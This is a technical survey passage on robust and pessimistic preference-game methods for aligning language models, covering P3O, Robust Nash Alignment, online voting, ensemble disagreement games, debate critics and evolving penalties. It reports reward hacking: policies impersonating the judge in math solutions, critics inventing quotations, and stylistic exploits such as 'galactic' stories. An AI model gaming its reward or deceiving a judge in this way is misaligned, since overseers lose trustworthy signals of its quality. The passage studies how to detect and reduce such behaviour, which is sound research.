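A synthetic experiment can remove this uncertainty. Researchers replace people with one preference function, which they treat as the "gold" standard, and then take the following steps.

1. The gold function labels a limited set of response pairs.
2. A smaller oracle learns from those labels.
3. The policy trains in the oracle's game.
4. The gold function judges the finished policy.

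The gold function defines the truth, so it has no errors of its own. Researchers can add a chosen bias to the labels and see how far the policy follows it. They can also calculate the true duality gap if they limit the policy and its opponents to a fixed list of responses. For 64 responses, this takes 2,016 pairwise comparisons with the gold function. For a policy that writes freely, the best opponent is unknown, but researchers can train an opponent against the gold function and use its win rate to get a lower bound on the true gap.

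In their language model experiments, Munos, Gupta, Rosset, Zhang and their colleagues all used judges whose errors were unknown. Zhou and colleagues knew the true preference in their EGPO experiments, but they trained the policy directly on it.

Gupta and colleagues ran a small test of this kind without a language model, using three possible responses and a known table of preferences. They varied how often one of the responses appeared in a dataset of 500 comparisons. For each objective, they searched a grid of policies for the best one and measured its worst true win rate against the responses that the data covered. If people disliked the rarely sampled response, a pessimistic objective that kept the opponent close to the data gave the safest policy. If people liked that response, a method that simply trusted the estimated preferences could do better, because even a few comparisons were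 sometimes enough to show that the response was good.

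## Pessimistic and robust versions of the game

Ordinary solvers for preference games treat the oracle as exact. A pessimistic solver searches for a policy that does reasonably well under every preference function consistent with the data. This works well with scalar rewards, but in a preference game the most direct version can push the policy towards responses that nobody has judged.

### The worst opponent and the worst preference function

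Ye and colleagues proposed the direct version for language models. Their algorithm fits the oracle P̂ by maximum likelihood, then keeps every candidate function that makes similar predictions on the recorded comparisons. The squared differences from P̂, summed over all comparisons, may not exceed log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted chance that the set misses P*. If 𝒫 is the resulting set, the algorithm solves

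max over π of [ min over π′ and over P in 𝒫 of P(π ≻ π′) ],

plus the usual KL terms. The guaranteed loss shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons, but only under unilateral coverage, which Ye and colleagues don't expect to hold for long texts. According to Gupta and colleagues, earlier work never tested this approach in experiments because the optimisation is so hard.

Gupta and colleagues show what happens without that coverage. Suppose there are three responses and no KL penalty, and the data establish that y₁ always beats y₂. No comparison includes y₃, so 𝒫 allows y₃ any win probability against each of the other two. The policy gives the three responses probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃.

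1. If the opponent always gives y₃, the worst preference function has y₃ beat both of the others. The policy then only scores when it also gives y₃ and ties, so its win rate is π₃/2.
2. If the opponent always gives y₁, the worst function has y₁ beat y₃. The policy's win rate is then π₁/2.
3. The guaranteed win rate is therefore at most the smaller of π₁/2 and π₃/2. Since π₁ and π₃ add up to at most one, it can't exceed 0.25.
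4. The policy that gives y₁ and y₃ half the time each reaches 0.25. For any fixed preference function, the worst opponent can be a single response, and this policy wins at least 25% of the time against y₁ or y₃ and at least 50% against y₂.

The pessimistic policy therefore gives y₃ half the time, although there is no evidence that anyone likes it.

Let γ be the true probability that people prefer y₁ to y₃. A policy that always gives y₁ ties with the pessimistic policy half the time and faces y₃ the other half. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins with probability 0.25 + γ/2. If y₃ is gibberish and γ is 1, it wins 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues define γ the same way but give the result as 1/2 + γ/2. That can't be right, because it would be 100% for γ = 1, even though y₁ ties with itself. Their formula is correct if γ is the amount by which the probability of preferring y₁ to y₃ exceeds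 1/2.

They also write that the pessimistic policy can be "arbitrarily dispreferred" to a covered one, which becomes true as unjudged responses are added but isn't true with three responses. Suppose there are nine unjudged responses, and no preferences among them or between them and y₁ are known. The same calculation then gives y₁ and each of the nine equal probability. If all nine are gibberish, y₁ beats this policy 95% of the time.

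Scalar rewards avoid this problem because a policy's average score doesn't depend on an opponent. The least favourable reward function gives y₃ a low score, which only hurts policies that use y₃. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes the usual standard for such methods, a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. In a preference game, the opponent can use y₃ too, so the policy must be robust to y₃ being excellent as well as terrible.

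A better algorithm for the same goal wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the impossibility theorem in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* holds even when the learner has only a small set of candidate functions that is guaranteed to include P*.

A KL penalty helps somewhat, because it also applies to the opponent. If y₃'s win probability is 0.5 higher than that of the other responses, a penalty of τ = 0.1 lets the best opponent multiply the odds of y₃ by e⁵, or about 150, so a response with a reference probability of one in a million remains very rare. At τ = 0.008 the factor is e^62.5, and the penalty gives almost no protection. *Beyond Pessimism* relies on KL regularisation instead of explicit pessimism, and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) applies the same idea to games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

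### Limiting the opponent to covered responses

Gupta and colleagues change the goal to a restricted game, which keeps the worst-case preference function but limits the opponent to policies that the data cover well. In the example, the opponent can no longer give y₃, so always giving y₁ guarantees a tie. Putting any probability on y₃ lowers that guarantee, because y₁ might beat y₃.

They define coverage by how much the preference functions in 𝒫 disagree. A set of policies is covered with constant C if, for any two functions in 𝒫, the mean squared difference on pairs of responses drawn from any two policies in the set is at most C times the mean squared difference on pairs from the data distribution. This holds if every policy in the set gives each response at most √C times as often as the data distribution does. Policies further from the data can also be covered if the functions in 𝒫 share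 enough structure, for instance if they are all linear in the same features.

If P* is in 𝒫, the restricted solution π_r satisfies

P*(π_r ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

for every covered policy π. Here ε is an upper bound on the average absolute difference between any two functions in 𝒫 on pairs from the data distribution. The proof compares π_r with the covered policy that would be the Nash policy of the restricted game under P*. That policy never does worse than a tie against covered opponents under P*, and on covered contests no function in 𝒫 can differ from P* by much. Since π_r has the best worst-case win rate, it does at least as well.

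The factor of 2 isn't needed, because a squared difference between two probabilities is never larger than the difference itself. The same proof then gives 1/2 − √(Cε). Even this bound guarantees nothing at ε = 0.01 once C reaches 25, which already happens if covered policies may give a response five times as often as the data do.

The guarantee does not extend to responses outside the covered set, which matters if y₃ is good. The table shows how often the better of y₁ and y₃ beats each policy, assuming people always prefer it to the other.

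| Policy | y₁ is better | y₃ is better |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pessimism (half y₁, half y₃) | 75% | 75% |
| Restricted pessimism (always y₁) | 50% | 100% |

The restriction relies on the assumption that unjudged responses are mostly bad. This assumption is reasonable for random strings of words, which vastly outnumber good answers, but less safe for good kinds of answers that the reference policy almost never produces.

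### How P3O approximates the restricted game

Computing the restricted solution exactly is impractical for a language model, so P3O, Gupta and colleagues' method, replaces each difficult part with something easier to compute. One training step goes as follows.

1. Form an opponent by mixing an exponential moving average of the policy's past versions with the data policy. The mixture is geometric, and the data policy has weight α.
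2. Change the policy to raise its win rate against this opponent under the current preference model, minus a KL penalty.
3. Change the preference model to lower the same win rate, plus λ times the divergence between its predictions and the original oracle's on pairs like those in the data.
4. Move the average of past policies slightly towards the new policy. In the experiments each new version had a weight of 0.0025, so the average looked back over roughly 400 steps.

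The first approximation replaces the covered set with KL penalties on the opponent, which discourage uncovered responses without forbidding them. The second replaces the worst opponent with the mixture in step 1. The policy's win rate against any opponent is at least as high as its win rate against the worst one, so P3O maximises an upper bound on the quantity it is meant to raise, and the theorem no longer applies. The third replaces the hard boundary of 𝒫 with the penalty in step 3.

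That last penalty is what makes P3O trust the oracle where data are dense. Suppose the preference model could adjust each pair of responses separately. Let w be the rate at which the policy gives y and the opponent gives y′, minus the rate of the reverse, divided by the pair's frequency in the data. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

P̂ − P = w · P(1 − P)/λ,

where P̂ is the original oracle's probability that y beats y′ and P is the pessimistic one. With λ = 32, the value chosen for summarisation, an original verdict of 0.90 falls to 0.897 at w = 1, to 0.86 at w = 10 and to 0.28 at w = 100. A real network can't adjust each pair separately, so lowering the score of one long answer probably lowers the scores of others too.

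Another weakness follows from the formula: pessimism has no effect when the policy and its opponent are identical, because two copies of one policy tie under any antisymmetric function, making w zero for every pair. With α = 0, the opponent consists only of past versions of the policy, so pessimism acts on whatever the policy does more often now than it did a few hundred steps ago, and would fade if the policy stopped changing. A positive α avoids this by keeping the data policy in the opponent, but Gupta and colleagues chose α = 0 for both language tasks. They argue that α makes no difference when the reference and data policies are similar. That is true of the exact objective, but the algorithm replaces the reference policy with the average of past policies.

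Their language-model results suggest that the pressure lasted long enough to limit verbosity. P3O used a KL penalty of only 10⁻⁵, so something other than closeness to the reference policy must have kept the summaries short.

Gupta and colleagues' three-response test avoids most of these approximations because it searches a grid instead of training a network. Pessimism was safest in this test when people disliked the rarely sampled response, y₃, but two features of the set-up favoured pessimism. The researchers used the true preferences to make the uncertainty set just wide enough to contain them, which a developer can't do. They also left responses with a probability below 5% out of the score, so a policy's score didn't fall if a rarely sampled y₃ would have beaten it.

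### A fixed budget around the oracle

*Robust Nash Alignment*, by Ahmed and colleagues, uses the same kind of objective with a different set of preference functions. An adversary may move the oracle's probabilities, but each change uses part of a fixed budget ρ. Changing a pair's probability from P̂ to P costs the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities,

P · log(P/P̂) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − P̂)),

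and the costs over all pairs may not exceed ρ. Reversing a preference of 0.51 to 0.49 costs only 0.0008, while reducing 0.8 to an even split costs 0.22. The method therefore protects mainly against fragile consensus, the reliance on tiny leads.

The exact problem is hard because the adversary chooses an opponent and a preference function together, and the win rate multiplies the two. Substituting in the best KL-penalised opponent leaves a concave function to minimise over a convex set. Such a function can have many local minima on the boundary, and finding the lowest is NP-hard in general. The difficulty comes from the KL penalty, because without it the worst opponent is a single response. For a short list of responses, a developer could then solve one easy problem for each and take the worst result.

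Ahmed and colleagues replace the hard limit with a price γ for each unit of divergence. This gives a game with four players and the payoff

J(π, π′; P) + γ · ( D(P‖P̂) − ρ ),

where J is the usual penalised payoff and D is the total cost of the changes. The policy π and the price γ maximise it, while the opponent π′ and the preference function P minimise it. If the adversary exceeds its budget, the price rises. All four players update at once with optimistic mirror descent, and the algorithm returns the average policy.

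The substitute overstates a policy's worst-case payoff by at most δ, an error that comes from keeping all probabilities between δ and 1 − δ. After T rounds, the average policy's worst-case payoff falls short of the best possible by at most a term of order 1/(δT), plus δ, plus ργ_min, where γ_min is the smallest γ allowed. Choosing δ near 1/√T makes the first two terms shrink as 1/√T, but the third doesn't shrink with more training.

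A developer also cannot simply set γ_min close to zero. If the opponent changes by s and the preference function by t, the product in the win rate can contribute up to s·t, while the penalties contribute at least τs²/2 + 2γt². The convergence proof needs the penalties to outweigh the product for all s and t, which requires τγ to be at least 1/4. The third term is therefore at least ρ/(4τ). This equals 1 at τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, a setting from the tabular experiment, so the guarantee is vacuous there. The term disappears under the further assumption that the best γ always lies in the allowed range. The proven bound on the number of rounds also contains a factor of e^(1/τ), about 500 million at τ = 0.05, though the algorithm may need far fewer rounds.

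### Three experiments with Robust Nash Alignment

Ahmed and colleagues state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees. Each one uses a variant of the algorithm that suits its scale.

The first has 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, y₁ beats y₂ by 0.015 to 0.04, while y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁ by 0.25 to 0.40. The score is the worst-case payoff, including KL terms, against an adversary with a given budget. At a budget of 0.2, ordinary Nash training ended 0.032 below the best possible score, and robust training ended 0.0014 below it. For training and test budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the robust policy scored higher than the ordinary one on all 60 prompts, by an average of 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 respectively.

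The paper says the adversary's budget is too small to reverse the two large margins, but this doesn't fit its own cost formula, under which levelling a margin of 0.25 costs 0.14. A budget of 0.4 is enough to level one of the large margins on about four prompts in five, so some of the measured benefit comes from protection against big errors as well as fragile ones.

The second experiment used 8,000 opening sentences from film reviews, with eight continuations for each. Three simulated groups of annotators preferred detailed, concise or balanced writing, and the oracle was an equal mixture of the three. Ahmed and colleagues drew 600 altered preference functions and counted how many gave the robust policy a win rate of at least 50% against the ordinary Nash policy. With τ = 0.01 and a training budget of 0.01, the share was 98.6% for small alterations, with a budget of 0.05, and 84.4% for large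 ones, with a budget of 0.50. A training budget of 0.15 lowered these shares to 93.4% and 76.6%. Altering the mixture of the three groups gave similar results.

The robust policy's advantage was greatest near the original oracle, which is odd for a test of robustness. By definition, no policy beats a Nash policy more than half the time under the preference function that policy was trained on, so a robust policy should have little or no advantage near the original oracle and gain one further away. One possible reason is that the baseline solved a game with a KL penalty, which the score doesn't include. Ties and win rates as low as 50.1% also count as successes, so the percentages don't show how much the robust policy won by, or whether it won because of its robustness.

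In the third experiment, small language models trained for 5,000 steps to summarise online posts, with τ = 0.005. A small network adjusted the oracle's verdicts, and the budget limited the average change per sampled pair instead of the total change. Three larger models compared the robust policy's summaries with those of Nash-MD on 1,000 posts. The table gives the robust policy's win rates in per cent, with a sampling error of about three points.

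| Policy and oracle | ρ | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, PairRM | 0.01 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, PairRM | 0.05 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Bradley–Terry | 0.01 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Bradley–Terry | 0.05 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 2B, Bradley–Terry | 0.01 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 2B, Bradley–Terry | 0.05 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 58.3 |

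With the larger budget, the robust policy won all nine comparisons by more than the sampling error. With the smaller budget, it clearly won four, clearly lost one and roughly tied the rest. This is the best evidence for the method, since the judges took no part in training.

The source of the gain is less certain. Besides altering the oracle, the robust method trains a separate opponent, whereas Nash-MD uses a mixture of the policy and the reference. A run with the separate opponent and an unaltered oracle would distinguish the two effects. With Nemotron as judge, the result for Qwen rose by 24 points with the larger budget under one oracle and fell by 20 under the other, so differences between training runs may be large. In all four pairs of summaries printed in the paper, the robust policy's summary is 5 to 14 words longer. Ahmed and colleagues don't report average lengths or say whether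 they showed the judges each pair in both orders.

### Which errors each method misses

Both methods protect only against preference functions inside their sets. The table compares a set that follows the data, which P3O approximates, with a set that has a total budget of 0.2 around the oracle. The third row uses the earlier example of technical answers, which 70% of annotators but only 40% of users prefer.

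| Error | Set that follows the data | Budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle 0.51, truth 0.49, few votes | included | included (cost 0.0008) |
| Oracle 0.9, truth 0.1, response never judged | included | excluded (cost 1.76) |
| Oracle 0.7, truth 0.4, many votes, one pair | excluded | barely included (cost 0.19) |
| The same error on 16 pairs | excluded | excluded (cost 3.07) |

The second row is the kind of error that preference hacking exploits. A network may confidently overrate a response unlike any in its training data, and a fixed budget does not discount that confidence. P3O does better here because it gives little weight to confidence that nearby data doesn't support.

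P3O's kind of pessimism fails when biased votes produce a confident estimate, and more data makes the problem worse. After 10,000 votes from the wrong population, the standard error around 0.7 is less than 0.005, so the set almost certainly excludes the true value of 0.4. P* is then outside 𝒫, and the restricted game's guarantee no longer holds.

A fixed budget can cover such a bias on a single pair, but a systematic bias affects many pairs, and correcting each one uses more of the budget. If four of eight responses are technical, the bias affects 16 pairs, and correcting them all would take 15 times the budget. The language-model version instead applies its limit to the average over pairs, so at ρ = 0.05 the adversary could lower every verdict of 0.70 to about 0.55. That covers a mild bias on every pair, but not one so large that the true value is 0.40.

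*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* deals directly with errors in the votes. It assumes that an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way, and first fits Bradley–Terry rewards with a method designed to withstand such changes. The gap grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover everything, and as √ε under unilateral coverage. This suits a few malicious or careless annotators, but the technical-answer bias is larger. If we treat the users' votes as the clean data, the bias amounts to altering 30% of them, and √0.3 is about 0.55 before any constants. The paper's algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium take too long to run, so it offers a faster one for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

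### What robustness costs when the oracle is right

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.7, the oracle is exactly right and there is no KL penalty. With a budget below 0.087, the adversary can't make B the favourite, so the robust policy always gives A and loses nothing by being robust. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can set the probability between 0.39 and 0.95. The robust policy then gives B about 19% of the time, and a rival that always gives A beats it 53.8% of the time. Its worst-case win rate is 41.4%, compared with 39.4% for a policy that always gives A. In this case, the loss when the oracle is right is nearly twice the gain when the oracle is as wrong as the budget allows.

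The tabular experiment shows the same drawback. Policies trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than ordinary Nash policies when the test budget was 0.05 or 0.10, and at 0.05 they were worse on every prompt. P3O has a different drawback, which is that it passes over good responses missing from the data.

A developer therefore has to choose the amount of pessimism carefully. Ahmed and colleagues suggest letting domain experts or users set ρ, or deriving it from the number of comparisons. The number of comparisons determines the likely size of the sampling error but not how far the annotators' tastes differ from the users', so a budget derived from it will be too small when the main error is bias.

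## Finding and correcting the oracle's errors

Pessimism and KL penalties limit the damage a faulty oracle can do, but they do not correct its errors. Correcting them requires information the oracle lacks, such as new human votes, a critic's objections to a response, or a description of the bias that training is exploiting.

### New votes on the policy's own responses

Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can cover the responses a trained policy will give, so they alternate between training and collecting votes. One round of their online algorithm goes as follows.

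1. Fit the preference model to all the votes collected so far.
2. Solve the penalised game that this model defines. The solution is the *main agent*.
3. Choose a second policy, the *enhancer*, whose win rate against the main agent is as uncertain as possible. The uncertainty is large if some other candidate preference function disagrees with the fitted model about this contest while nearly matching it on the existing votes.
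4. For a batch of prompts, draw one response from each policy, collect a vote on each pair and add the votes to the data.

After enough rounds, at least one of the main agents is close to the equilibrium under P*. The number of rounds depends on how often a model that fits all the old comparisons can still mispredict new ones. This guarantee doesn't need unilateral coverage, because the enhancer seeks out the missing comparisons. It doesn't identify the best round, so the developer has to pick one with a validation set.

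The theory assumes that every vote comes from P*. In the experiments, a preference model built on Llama 3 8B supplied the votes and was treated as P*. Judged by that model after three rounds, the online policy won 78% of the time against an offline policy trained on a fixed dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, the online policy's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the offline policy. The GPT-4 result is stronger evidence for the online policy because GPT-4 was not used in training.

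The experiments also replaced the search for uncertainty with a simpler method, in which the enhancer drew four responses from the main agent and kept the winner of a tournament. Because the enhancer only chooses among the main agent's own samples, it will rarely produce a kind of answer that the main agent almost never writes. A tournament among four responses takes three verdicts, while the offline baselines used one per prompt, so some of the gain may come from extra labels.

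Fresh votes can help even without an enhancer. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study iterative DPO when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model and every label comes from the true preference. A large enough first batch moves the policy towards the target, so the next batch contains more of the relevant responses and each vote is more informative. With a coverage coefficient of C and a target error of ε, the number of votes grows as C · log(1/ε), while a method that samples only from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. For C = 10⁶ and ε = 0.01, that is 4.6 million votes against 10 billion, ignoring constants. The advantage can't continue to arbitrarily small errors, because individual votes are noisy and any method needs on the order of 1/ε² of them.

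The first batch still has to be about as large as C, so sampling from the latest policy doesn't remove the need for many samples after a poor start. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves a related result for INPO, which samples only from its current policy. In the paper's worst case, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant until the number of samples approaches e^(1/(4τ)), which is about 12 at τ = 0.1 and about 4 × 10¹³ at τ = 0.008.

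The paper's remedy, ENPO, adds an explorer policy. The explorer samples responses on which the current policy could still differ most from some alternative policy, given the limits earlier samples place on that difference. ENPO then estimates each sampled response's win rate directly from votes, without fitting a preference model. This removes the exponential term but takes many votes. The schedule in the proof uses t²(t + 1) votes in round t, or 1,100 in the tenth round and about a million in the hundredth.

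The experiments used DENPO, a lighter version with a less compute-intensive substitute for the explorer and a frozen reward model in place of P*. After three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DENPO's best setting scored 47.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and INPO's best scored 45.8, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The methods differed mainly in how large a step they could take. With a step size eight times the default and a weaker KL penalty, INPO fell to 26.8, below the starting model's 28.6, while DENPO reached its best score. This is good evidence that DENPO is more stable, but not that exploration corrects the oracle, because the frozen model defined every label.

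### What a frozen labeller can't add

Many self-play methods generate new responses in every round but use the same frozen oracle to compare them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human labels and AI labels as separate sources of data, and defines bias as any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and people's. Collecting more AI labels improves the estimate of the AI's probabilities but doesn't reduce this difference.

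Suppose people are evenly split between two responses, but the oracle gives one of them a probability of 0.7. A hundred human votes would be enough to show that the oracle is wrong, while a million of its own labels would only confirm the 0.7.

The new labels add no information about P*, because they come from P̂ alone, but they can still help a solver, which needs the oracle's ratings of the policy's latest responses. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

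### A game that looks for disputed comparisons

Human votes are expensive, so it matters which pairs people judge. About 400 votes on pairs that differ only in their use of bullet points would measure how often people prefer bullet points to within five percentage points. But someone first has to suspect that bullet points are a problem. An error that affects one pair in 10,000 would rarely appear in a random sample of 400.

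Formenti and colleagues train two language models to find such pairs. Their target is an *adversarial triplet*, a prompt with two responses on which the preference model reverses a clear human preference. They use an ensemble of preference models, so let P̄ be the average of its predictions. A triplet is adversarial at margin m if

(P*(y ≻ y′) − 1/2) · (P̄(y ≻ y′) − 1/2) < 0 and |P*(y ≻ y′) − 1/2| > m.

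The first condition says that people and the ensemble favour different responses. The second rules out near-ties, where a reversal matters little.

Neither condition can be checked during training, because P* is unknown on new responses. The method instead uses V(y, y′), the variance of the ensemble's predictions, because models that fit the same kind of data but make different predictions on a new pair are probably extrapolating. For example, if five models predict 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the variance is 0.005.

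The two language models then play a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves after seeing the other's move. The Leader, π, writes a response y. The Follower, ω, reads it and writes an alternative y′ on which the ensemble disagrees as much as possible, while the Leader tries to write responses that leave little room for disagreement. With KL penalties for both players, the objective is

min over π, max over ω: E[V(y, y′)] + τ_L · KL(π‖π_ref) − τ_F · KL(ω‖ω_ref).

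Unlike the equilibrium of a preference game, the solution has an explicit formula:

ω*(y′ | y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | y) · exp(V(y, y′)/τ_F),

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · Z(y)^(−τ_F/τ_L),

where Z(y) is the average of exp(V(y, y′)/τ_F) over the reference Follower's alternatives to y. The formula is explicit because the Follower sees y before it answers, so its best reply doesn't depend on how often the Leader gives y. The Leader then shifts probability towards responses with a small Z, which are hard to turn into a disputed comparison.

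The game rewards only disagreement between the models, measured by variance. On a fixed test set, closeness of P̄ to one half was better at detecting errors. Among the 10% of pairs that each signal flagged most strongly, P̄ was wrong on 47.5% for closeness to one half and 40.6% for variance. But the Follower could maximise closeness to one half by copying the Leader's response, since every antisymmetric model gives two identical texts a probability of exactly one half. Copying would not increase the variance, which is zero when all the models give the same probability.

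### How many real reversals the game found

The experiment used five preference models with 1.5 billion parameters each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger language model, labelled their training data and stood in for P*. After training the Leader and Follower, Formenti and colleagues compared them with the untrained pair on new prompts. They called a comparison a candidate if its variance was in the top 10% for the untrained pair. They then queried DeepSeek 11 times on each of 1,600 comparisons per pair of models to find the reversals.

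| Share of all generated comparisons | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates (from a larger sample) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Candidates that reverse the preference | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, with a true margin above 0.3 | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All reversals, candidates or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the yield of reversals among candidates but nearly halved the number of reversals overall, a drop that Formenti and colleagues acknowledge. The drop matters because human votes cost more than generated text. If a developer sends only the candidates to annotators, about 30% of the trained pair's candidates turn out to be reversals. The table implies a rate of roughly 44% for the untrained pair. The untrained models would therefore have found more errors per vote, but would have had to generate about three times as many comparisons to supply the same number of candidates.

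The trained pair could still be useful if it finds errors that ordinary sampling misses and that a policy would later exploit. That would require retraining the preference models on those errors and then training a new policy against the retrained models, which Formenti and colleagues leave to future work.

Disagreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that the models share. In the earlier example of technical answers, five models trained on the same annotators' votes would all predict about 0.7 where the true share of users is 0.4, so the variance would be close to zero and would not lead the Follower to those answers. An ensemble mainly reveals errors from limited data and extrapolation, much like the uncertainty set behind P3O.

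The experiment can't measure how common shared errors from biased labels are, because the same DeepSeek model labelled the data and defined the truth. Still, the variance signal missed many errors. On the fixed test set, the ensemble was wrong on 8% of the tenth of pairs where its models disagreed least, and about five in six of all its errors lay outside the tenth where they disagreed most. Models trained on votes from different groups of people, or built on different base models, would probably share fewer mistakes.

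### A critic for the judge

A judge can become more accurate without retraining if it receives better information about the response. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), using mathematics problems, where an answer key shows when the judge is wrong. A policy writes a solution, and the same policy, acting as critic, writes an objection. A weaker, frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. Training does not use the answer key. In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution.

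The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its policy learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a policy trained on the answer key, so debate closed 45% of the gap between those two.

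Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy then stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training alone wouldn't easily explain the higher peak.

The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won on almost every prompt by writing long objections. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable.

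Debate helps most when the judge can check the critic's objection. A critic can point to the line where a calculation goes wrong, but it can't show the judge what share of users like bullet points. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments on subjective tasks.

### When the judge chose between two solutions

Kenton and colleagues also ran a preliminary test without a critic, in which the judge chose between two of the policy's solutions. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one. Instead, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in a baseline with the same number of judgements. They report that the judge's choices depended on factors other than correctness.

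A likely reason is that the two solutions in many pairs don't differ in correctness. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two in a pair are independent, both are right or both are wrong 58% of the time. The judge still has to pick a winner, so it chooses by style or confidence. When the judge scores solutions separately, two correct ones can both earn the full reward, so training is less likely to favour one style over another.

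Comparison is therefore not a safeguard by itself. This matters for preference games because a response's expected reward in the test is its win rate against the current policy, which self-play also uses. An oracle that can detect ties would remove much of the false signal.

The test provides much less evidence about Nash methods. It didn't use a mixture of past or reference policies as an opponent, and nobody measured how close the policy came to an equilibrium. The judge was a prompted language model, not a preference model trained on human comparisons. Mathematics also has correct answers, so the test couldn't show the benefit of pairwise preferences when people's choices form a cycle.

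### Penalties written during training

Another way to correct the oracle is to monitor what the policy learns and penalise bad behaviours as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) do this for a scalar Bradley–Terry reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a method called Dynalize.

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses. It also sees their reward scores and whether training is making each response more or less likely.
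2. It looks for an undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty describing it.
3. A smaller model checks every new response against all active penalties. Each one that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.
4. When none of the sampled responses triggers a penalty any longer, the method removes it.

Dynalize was tested on replies by a clinical counsellor and on short stories. The benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for writing, were not used in training.

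| | Reward model only | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, after 200 steps | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, after 200 steps | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward score kept rising while benchmark scores fell from their peak. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But Dynalize's advantage was slightly larger when Kimi-K3 judged the replies instead, with final scores of 4.06 against 3.54.

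Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the errors already found, a step that Formenti and colleagues had left open. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each comparing a highly scored response free of penalised habits with a response that had one. A new policy also exploited the retrained model, mostly through different habits. Accuracy on the test set had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and did not indicate that the model could still be exploited.

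Retraining may still help, because this result came from only one round, with new labels from the penalties and the old reward model rather than from people. In the simulation reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, fresh labels from the gold standard in every round reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

Nobody in these studies has tried evolving penalties with a pairwise oracle, but the idea carries over with some changes. Simply subtracting a penalty from one response's win probability would break antisymmetry. A developer can instead treat the habit like the KL cost and charge both players for it:

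P̂(π ≻ π′) − λ · H(π) + λ · H(π′),

where H(π) is the share of π's responses that show the habit. The two players' payoffs still sum to one. If the oracle gives bulleted answers a win rate of 0.6 over plain ones and the true rate is 0.4, setting λ to 0.2 corrects the error exactly.

A penalty on single responses corrects an oracle's errors less well when the errors depend on which two responses are compared. In the earlier three-response example, the oracle was wrong only about C against A, putting C ahead by 0.4 when A should have been ahead by 0.1. A penalty of 0.5 on C corrects that comparison but raises B's lead over C from the true 0.1 to 0.6. The Nash policy then always gives A, which is correct here, but in a larger game the new error could change the equilibrium.

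The size of the penalty also matters more for win rates than for reward scores. Dynalize subtracts 0.5 from reward scores that averaged around 11 or 12 for stories. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting 0.5 would suppress almost any habit, including ones that people like. Even λ = 0.2 would be a mistake if people preferred bulleted answers 60% of the time. A language model can detect that bullet points are spreading, but choosing λ requires knowing how much people like them. The 400 votes on matched pairs would measure that.
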